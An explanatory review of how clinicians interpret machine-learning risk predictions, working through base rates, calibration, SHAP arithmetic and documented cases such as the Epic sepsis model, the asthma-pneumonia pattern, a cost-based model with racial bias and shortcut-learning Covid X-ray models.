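# How clinicians interpret machine-learning predictions, and whether explanations prevent misreading

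## What a clinical prediction says and how it can be misread

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's data to estimate whether the patient has a disease, will develop one or will get worse. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces software that advises doctors back to the rule-based systems of the late 1950s. People wrote the rules for those early systems, whereas in machine learning an algorithm fits the rules to past cases, and the result can be too large for anyone to read. Such models are now common in hospitals. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs (Wong, Currey and colleagues, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary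 Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

Clinicians can misread the predictions of machine-learning models. To prevent this, researchers have proposed adding explanations, which are displays meant to show why a model gave its prediction. Judging whether they work requires some knowledge of statistics, because many misreadings happen when a clinician takes a correct number to refer to something it doesn't.

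### From patient records to a prediction

To train a model, developers gather records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Each record supplies inputs, such as age, heart rate and blood tests, and the outcome as a label. The algorithm compares its predictions with the labels, adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers then test the model on patients they held back. When the model reads images, the inputs are pixels. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists a chest X-ray model trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays. The Epic model has 66 inputs and adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

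In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) describe how sepsis was defined for the Epic model. A patient's record had to show three things: an order for a body fluid culture, an order for antibiotics, and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. Because the first two depend on clinicians' decisions, a septic patient whom nobody suspected of having sepsis would be labeled as not having it.

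Predictions come in several forms. Some models give a probability, such as a 12% risk of a heart attack within ten years. The Epic model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital picks a threshold above which an alert appears. Other models assign a class, or category. The Covid-19 model shown to doctors in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) classed each patient as "Hospital" or "Home". Other systems suggest a treatment, as in the prescribing experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, gives both a probability and one of four risk categories, according to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (2026).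 Alerts and classes omit information. For example, an alert looks the same whether the score has just crossed the threshold or is 95.

### One alert, worked through

Take a ward where 5% of patients have sepsis, and an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the alert appears. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it does not. The 5% is the base rate, or prevalence. For 1,000 patients the counts are:

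| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alerts 40 are true, which is about 30%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it is the figure a clinician needs when an alert appears. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

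How often an alert is right depends heavily on the base rate. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, the same alert would be right two times in three.

A common wrong answer is 80%, which confuses the chance of an alert given sepsis with the chance of sepsis given an alert. Clinicians often make this mistake with diagnostic tests, and *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (2023) cites earlier work in which they got the right answer only about 10% of the time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports that some physicians instead give the difference between sensitivity and specificity. That would be −10% here, so a more likely mistake is to subtract the false-alarm rate from sensitivity and get 80 − 10 = 70%. Both 80% and 70% ignore the base rate and make the alert look more than twice as reliable as it is.

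The alert is still useful because it raises the probability of sepsis from 5% to 30%, and only about 1% of the 865 patients without an alert have sepsis. A 30% chance can easily justify a blood test, but it is a poor reason to stop considering other diagnoses.

Real sepsis alerts can do worse. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the Epic model over 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area while its output was hidden from staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays; sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. These figures count each stay as one case, using its highest score (for septic patients, the highest in the eight hours before onset). When the team instead assessed each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a doctor on shift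 would see.

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. Discrimination does not depend on a threshold. It is how well the model gives higher risks to patients who have the outcome than to patients who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still get every risk wrong, since halving all the risks does not change the ranking.

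Poor calibration can change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which discriminate about equally well (AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776). But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Evaluations of machine-learning models nonetheless omit calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026).

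### Ways to misread a prediction

The Epic model's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 but is not an absolute probability, so reading a score of 30 as a 30% risk is a mistake. The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. Wong and colleagues calculated the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, although every site had tuned the model on its own past records. A score of 30 would be far above that threshold at Michigan and below it at Emory. Predictions that are true probabilities can also be inaccurate in a new place or at a later time. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer, and that changes in referral or treatment can worsen calibration over time.

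Base rate neglect, the error behind the 80% answer above, also affects experienced specialists. In a survey case about a wrist bone, only 11% of surgeons correctly weighed a low prior probability against a positive scan (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, 2026). The same arithmetic applies to an alert.

Another mistake is to read a prediction as a causal claim. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input. If an antibiotic order raises a patient's score, cancelling the order will lower the score without changing the infection. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) explains that the weight of an input in a risk model is not meant to show what would happen if someone changed that input. A patient may also be at high risk because no treatment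 works, so a high predicted risk does not establish that a particular therapy will help, as *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* (2026) warns.

Clinicians can easily mistake a patient's risk under usual care for the risk without treatment. To build QRISK3, a calculator for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, its developers used the records of people who were not taking statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) at the start, and ignored whether they began taking them later. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the resulting risk is for a population in which some people will get treatment, so it is lower than the risk of going untreated. Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 12% risk without a drug and an 8% risk with it, and half of them start the drug. Their recorded risk will be 10%. A doctor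 who means to treat everyone whose untreated risk exceeds 11% will see the 10% and withhold the drug from these patients, even though their untreated risk is 12%.

The word "risk" can in fact stand for four different quantities in the scheme of van Geloven and colleagues:

- the risk of the event whatever treatment follows, as in QRISK3;
- the risk of either the event or the treatment;
- the risk of the event before treatment starts, such as death on a transplant waiting list;
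- the risk if treatment never started.

Only the risk a patient would face if never treated can properly inform a decision to start treatment. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia point out in *Treatment Drop-in* (2021) that doctors who offer treatment to high-risk patients implicitly assume the model predicts this risk. It is hard to estimate, because developers must measure and correct for whatever influenced both the treatment decisions and the outcome. Some researchers also confuse this risk with the one their model predicts. In a review of Covid-19 models, *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) found that 64% of papers recommended their model for decision-making without an analysis suited to that use.

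Even a correct risk is an average over a group of patients, and an individual patient may differ from that group. Good calibration in the ordinary sense means that among patients given a 10% risk, 10 in 100 have the outcome. It does not mean that 10% is right for every type of patient in that group, a standard that Van Calster and colleagues call "utopic". In the Boston data, for example, overall specificity was 87.6%, but it was 99.2% in patients under 34 and 67.8% in those over 69. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, but alerts were right less often there (13.7% against 22.9%) because false alarms were much more frequent.

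Clinicians can also count the same evidence twice. A radiologist who becomes suspicious after seeing a shadow on an X-ray may treat a high probability from a model that processed the same X-ray as a second, independent opinion. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal dependence neglect. If the disease has a base rate of 10% and the shadow multiplies the odds by four, the probability of disease is about 31%. A model output based entirely on the same shadow adds no information, so the probability should stay at 31%, but a radiologist who multiplies the odds by four again gets 64%. Agarwal and colleagues show in a theoretical model that this error can make a prediction harmful to diagnosis, whereas giving the prediction too little weight cannot do so on its own.

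### What explanations add

An interpretable model, such as a points score or a logistic regression, is simple enough for a reader to follow how it reaches a prediction. Other models need post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction; SHAP, a family of methods based on game theory, is the best-known example. A heat map colours the regions of a medical image said to have influenced the prediction. Rule explanations restate one patient's prediction as a short chain of if-then conditions. Counterfactual explanations show what change in the inputs would have changed the prediction. A written rationale, usually generated by a large language model, gives reasons in ordinary language. Some of these methods are model-agnostic, so they work on any model using only its inputs and outputs, while model-specific methods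 use the internal structure of one type of model.

Explanations can lead clinicians to mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the patient. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small SHAP example in which the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%. Age accounts for +2 points, blood pressure for +4 and current medications for −1. The −1 means that the medication entry lowered the model's output by one point, which doesn't establish that the medications are protecting this patient. They may have a real benefit, or people on those drugs may see their doctors more often. Similarly, a well-known pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk because such patients had received aggressive care. An accurate explanation of that model would have shown asthma lowering the prediction.

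### Relying on a model, and two expectations about explanations

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following it when it is wrong. To measure either, researchers usually record a clinician's judgement before and after the prediction appears. The informative cases are those where the first judgement and the prediction disagree, and von Felten and colleagues sort them into four outcomes:

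| | Clinician keeps first judgement | Clinician switches to the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, model wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician wrong, model right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the model |

Clinicians rely on a model appropriately if they usually keep a correct first judgement when the model is wrong and usually switch from an incorrect one when the model is right. A clinician who always switches to the model's prediction does the second every time but never the first, so a study that reports only how often clinicians followed the model cannot show whether their reliance was appropriate. When the first judgement and the prediction agree, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the model.

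One hope is that explanations expose a model's errors. If a heat map highlights a corner of a chest X-ray that contains no lung, the radiologist has a reason to discard the prediction. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) argues that explanations can help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones even when they do not reproduce the model's exact reasoning.

Explanations may also make errors more convincing. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) call this the white box paradox in *Painting the black box white*. An explanation can be clear, reassuring and persuasive but still mislead, because explanations can be wrong like any other output. Bergomi and colleagues add that a persuasive explanation of incorrect advice can foster unwarranted trust. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports mixed signs. Users reflected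 for longer when they disagreed with the model, but earlier literature described a false impression of correctness.

Whether an explanation helps clinicians spot a wrong prediction depends largely on whether it looks different to them from the explanation of a right one. If a wrong sepsis alert and a right one both list "high lactate, fast heart rate", the explanation doesn't help clinicians tell them apart and may make them more confident in both.

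### Kinds of evidence

Documented cases show that a model can fail or be misread in a particular way, and sometimes what harm followed, but not how often this happens. Computational tests can measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. They need no human participants and are easy to repeat, but they don't show what a doctor would do with the display. Gambetti and colleagues advise against relying on them for the full evaluation of a system ready for use.

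In experiments with clinicians, researchers can vary whether an explanation appears and score the decisions against a reference diagnosis. With a proper comparison group, they can show that the explanation changed the decision. But these experiments lose most of the realism of clinical work, because the doctor typically reads old cases on a screen with no patient waiting. Interviews, surveys and think-aloud sessions (in which people talk through their reasoning as they work) reveal reasons and preferences that scores don't capture. However, a doctor who reports understanding an explanation may still have misread it.

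Studying systems in use involves real patients and real time pressure, but makes it harder to tell what effect a prediction had. Hospital records may not show whether anyone used the prediction, and a doctor whose treatment matches a model's recommendation might have chosen it anyway, as *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out. Good discrimination and calibration are not enough to establish a model's effect on patients, because the same model with the same threshold can lead to different outcomes depending on how a hospital uses it.

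## Documented cases of predictions that meant something else

Researchers have documented several clinical models whose predictions looked accurate but did not mean what a user would assume. In the best-known case, a pneumonia project, asthma appeared to protect patients.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

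The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Their risk was low only if they got intensive care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone would take "low risk" to mean that the patient could safely go home. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die in intensive care, that 20% would die at home, and that 11% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would give asthmatic patients a risk of 5%, but 20% would die if the hospital then sent them home.

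The team never used the neural networks on patients, so the error harmed nobody. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew how to correct it, but they could not inspect the networks for similar problems. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, they could see the weight responsible and change it.

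Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an interpretable additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate score for each input, and a reader can plot each score. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 versus 0.843), and the asthma pattern appeared again. The plots also showed lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. Predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because doctors don't usually order it for people who look healthy.

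A readable model shows a pattern but not its cause. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* with simulated hospital patients, for whom they had set every cause of kidney disease. Diabetes caused both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, but the model predicting kidney disease had no input for diabetes. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80. SHAP ranked insulin as its most influential input, although insulin had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. A doctor who stopped a patient's insulin on this basis would probably make the patient worse.

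In the same simulation, older age lowered the predicted risk, even though age was a cause of kidney disease. This happened because the data covered only hospital patients, and older people are often in hospital for other reasons. Carriero and colleagues point out that this pattern could be worth keeping in a model meant for similar patients. A doctor has to know how the data came about to tell whether an input that seems to work backwards is harmless, as age is here, or dangerous, as asthma was.

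### Predictions that make themselves true

If a hospital had acted on the asthma prediction, deaths would have risen and the model's error would have been visible in the hospital's records. Other predictions come true because people act on them. Medical Brief, a South African news site, quotes an illustration in which patients with a "poor predicted recovery" get less attention and fewer physiotherapy sessions, and some then recover more slowly.

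Suppose a hospital gives full physiotherapy to 100 frail and 100 fit patients after knee surgery. Sixty of the frail patients and 80 of the fit ones recover well. A model trained on these records gives frail patients a 60% chance of recovering well and fit ones an 80% chance. Physiotherapists are scarce, so the hospital cuts sessions for anyone with a predicted chance below 70%. With fewer sessions, only 40 of the next 100 frail patients recover well.

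| | Before the hospital uses the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients who recover | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Fit patients who recover | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Because of the model, 20 patients who would have recovered did not, and its AUC has gone up because the gap in recovery rates between frail and fit patients is now wider. Its calibration gets worse, since it still gives frail patients a 60% chance of recovery when only 40% now recover. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will give frail patients a 40% chance. That figure is well calibrated, and it seems to confirm that physiotherapy would be wasted on them.

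In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out mathematically which models harm a group of patients in this way while still discriminating well after deployment. They also proved that a model well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for decisions, because its use has not changed what happens to patients. In the example, the original model would have stayed calibrated only if 60 frail patients had still recovered with fewer sessions. In the published version, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations should look at a model's effect on treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as its accuracy.

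These are theoretical results and an invented example. They prove that the problem can occur and explain why a hospital that monitors only the AUC could miss it.

### The Epic sepsis model

In the pneumonia data, treatment had changed the outcome. In the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, clinicians' decisions also affected the label and the inputs, which included antibiotics. The developers had set the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. An alert could appear because a colleague had already noticed sepsis and begun treatment, but a doctor would take it as a warning of sepsis that staff might not have noticed.

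Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan published an evaluation that used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found an AUC of 0.63. According to the NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it sent alerts in 18% of all stays. By these figures, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

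A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), examined how much the model depended on what clinicians had already done. The researchers scored the model on 77,582 hospital stays in three ways, each leaving out more of the later predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

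| Predictions counted | AUC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four before the patient met the criteria, so the bottom row shows the situation in which clinicians could have learned something new from an alert.

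Part of the fall occurs because less information is available early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a basic model that used data such as vital signs and demographics but ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two conditions, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, which suggests that it had been drawing on clinicians' own suspicions.

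Neither study measured harm to patients. A missed case of sepsis would be harm caused by the model only if staff treated the patient later than they would have without it, perhaps because the lack of an alert reassured them. Kamran and colleagues also warn that false alarms could lead to needless antibiotics and take attention away from patients who have sepsis.

Epic released the second version in 2022, and it is much better. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the second version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. In patients whose sepsis it caught, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those signs, depending on the hospital system. So the second version does seem able to identify sepsis before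 clinicians suspect it. But it still gives many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

The definition of sepsis may also make the second version look more accurate than it is. As in the Boston evaluation by Tuttle and colleagues, the definition depended on clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. Staff in Boston could not see the scores, but here the model was already sending alerts, so an alert could lead a doctor to place the orders that made the prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the second version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because all four systems had already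 been using alerts from the first version.

The label that sepsis models are usually trained to predict may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many developers use for training. A model could therefore predict the label several hours ahead and still alert doctors after they would have wanted to start treatment. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a written case than on a busy ward, so the real gap could be smaller.

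### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems use commercial models to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these models cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used one at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

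The developers had trained the model to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, but a doctor would naturally take a high score to mean that the patient was very ill. Cost was a plausible substitute for illness because sicker people's care usually costs more. However, among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to reaching care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination.

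As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease. Yet the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a developer checking calibration by race would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

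This model was already in use, so the error affected who got help. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%. They did not measure the later health of the people who missed out.

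Doctors had background information on each patient, but the hospital's enrolment records show that they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as where a patient received primary care, so the records cannot fully isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement.

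The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to train the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The inputs and method stayed the same, and neither version used race as an input.

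### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn to predict them from something irrelevant. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. A radiologist would assume that such a model had found signs of infection in the lungs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to find out what the models learned.

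The training data were the main problem. Like the earlier groups, DeGrave and colleagues took images with and without Covid-19 from different places. They combined 408 X-rays of Covid-19 patients, which other researchers had collected from journal articles and websites, with 112,120 X-rays without Covid-19 from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections would therefore predict the diagnosis. The models did well on held-out images from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

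Heat maps gave a possible reason. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues next trained a second kind of network to alter images without Covid-19 until they resembled images with it, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often also added or removed letters and changed the image borders. Finally, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between images with and without Covid-19. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

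In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which had a watermark. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a useful shortcut. In a second version, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The models trained on the first version used the shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. But when they added the watermark to test images, heat maps from five popular attribution methods highlighted it for all the models, including those trained without watermarks. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter. The fall in AUC is therefore much stronger evidence that a model used the watermark than the heat maps are.

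So a heat map can highlight a left-right marker just because the marker is bright and sharp. Clark and colleagues used photographs of pets and the methods' default settings, so results for X-rays could differ. Their finding doesn't undermine the experiment in which DeGrave and colleagues swapped the marker and measured the effect on the prediction.

Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, including at other hospitals. If more men than women have Covid-19 in both places, a model could use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy. Treatment can also leave shortcuts in an image. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work on models that relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert to drain air or fluid from around the lungs. A model that recognises the tube is detecting patients whom doctors have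 already diagnosed, much as the first Epic model picked up antibiotic orders.

DeGrave and colleagues built their models for research, so the errors affected no patients. Later work has concentrated on the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) tested whether a network could separate images with and without Covid-19 by their sharpness or contrast alone. The network could do this in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found a year into the pandemic. It says more data does not necessarily help, and offers free software for checking a collection of X-rays before training.

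### How the errors came to light

Post hoc explanations helped reveal the problem only in the X-ray case, where they suggested what the models were using and the marker swap confirmed it. People found the asthma pattern by reading an interpretable model. Researchers found the other problems through validation, by changing which predictions they counted for the sepsis model and by comparing the cost model's scores with illness instead of spending.

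An explanation might have helped with the sepsis model. If an alert had listed a recent antibiotic order among its main reasons, a doctor could have guessed that the alert reflected a colleague's decision. An explanation seems less likely to have exposed the flaw in the cost model. An accurate feature attribution would have listed diagnoses, medications and past spending, which all seem reasonable signs of need, and would not have listed race. The flaw was that the model predicted cost instead of need, and showing its reasons would not have changed that.

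Such errors may be more or less common than these cases suggest. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the error in the cost case because they had the model's inputs, outputs and training objective. Companies rarely share these, so similar errors may exist in models that no outsider has examined. But a striking failure is more likely to be written up than a model that works as expected. Most of this research examined the models rather than their users. The asthma and X-ray errors never reached a clinician making a decision, and the enrolment records in the cost case show what doctors did with the scores but not what they thought the scores meant.

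## How explanation methods work and what their output shows

An explanation of a sepsis alert might list the model's inputs for that patient, with a number beside each. What a doctor can conclude from those numbers depends on how the explanation method calculates them.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players who contributed different amounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based SHAP on them. In SHAP, the players are the patient's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction.

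Take a model with two inputs, age and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The average predicted risk is 10%. For one patient, the prediction is 14% with only age known, 22% with only lactate known and 34% with both. SHAP has to divide the 24 points between 10% and 34%, but what each input adds depends on which comes first, so it averages over the two orders:

| Order | Age adds | Lactate adds |
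|---|---|---|
| Age first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 34 − 14 = 20 |
| Lactate first | 34 − 22 = 12 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 8 | 16 |

SHAP assigns 8 points to age and 16 to lactate. Separately, age would add only 4 points and lactate 12. The other 8 points arise because this model adds more points for high lactate at this patient's age. SHAP splits those 8 equally between age and lactate, so a bar chart would show 8 and 16 with no sign that the inputs interact.

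For any number of inputs, the share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over every such S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. The second is the change in the expected prediction when i is added to S. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has a weight of one half.

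Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of explaining a prediction as a sum of shares has all three of these properties. The shares and the average prediction add up to the patient's prediction. An absent input gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall. These are reasonable rules for dividing credit within a model, but the shares can satisfy them even when the model is wrong about the disease.

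The number of sets doubles with every added input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that exact calculation generally becomes infeasible above about 20 inputs. The Epic model has 66 inputs, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ sets. KernelSHAP, which works on any model, tries a sample of the sets and estimates the shares by regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate the exact shares quickly.

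Each share is relative to a reference, usually the average patient. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If a model adds 0.1 points of risk for each extra heartbeat per minute, and a patient has a heart rate of 110, heart rate's share is 3 points on a ward where the average is 80. In an intensive care unit where the average is 110, its share for the same patient would be 0, although the model uses heart rate in the same way. A share of zero therefore does not show that the model ignored an input. Padmanabhan and colleagues caution that the average patient in the data may not represent a typical clinical case.

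A reader can also mistake a difference in percentage points for a relative difference. In a heart disease example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, one patient's SHAP values add up to −0.19, which means the patient's predicted risk is 19 percentage points below the average, at about 34% rather than 53%. They also correctly describe this risk as about 36% below average, because 19 is about 36% of 53.

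### What "unknown" means

A model needs a value for every input, so calculating the prediction "with only lactate known" requires some way of filling in age. Interventional SHAP takes ages from other patients at random, whatever their lactate. Conditional SHAP takes them from patients whose lactate is like this patient's. If x denotes the patient's values and X those of a random patient, the two versions are:

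- Interventional: v(S) = the average of f(x for inputs in S, X for the rest)
- Conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) among patients who match x on the inputs in S

The versions agree when the inputs are independent, but can differ greatly when the inputs are correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that predicts how many hours a person sleeps. Its inputs are obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, but its predictions depend only on sleep apnoea. Suppose the average prediction is 7 hours and the prediction for one patient is 5. Among people as obese as this patient, the average prediction is 6, because many of them also have sleep apnoea.

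| | Obesity | Sleep apnoea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | −2 | −2 hours |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 hours |

In the conditional version of SHAP, learning about obesity first lowers the expected prediction by 1 hour, while learning about it second changes nothing. SHAP averages the two effects and attributes a half-hour reduction to obesity, even though the model never uses it.

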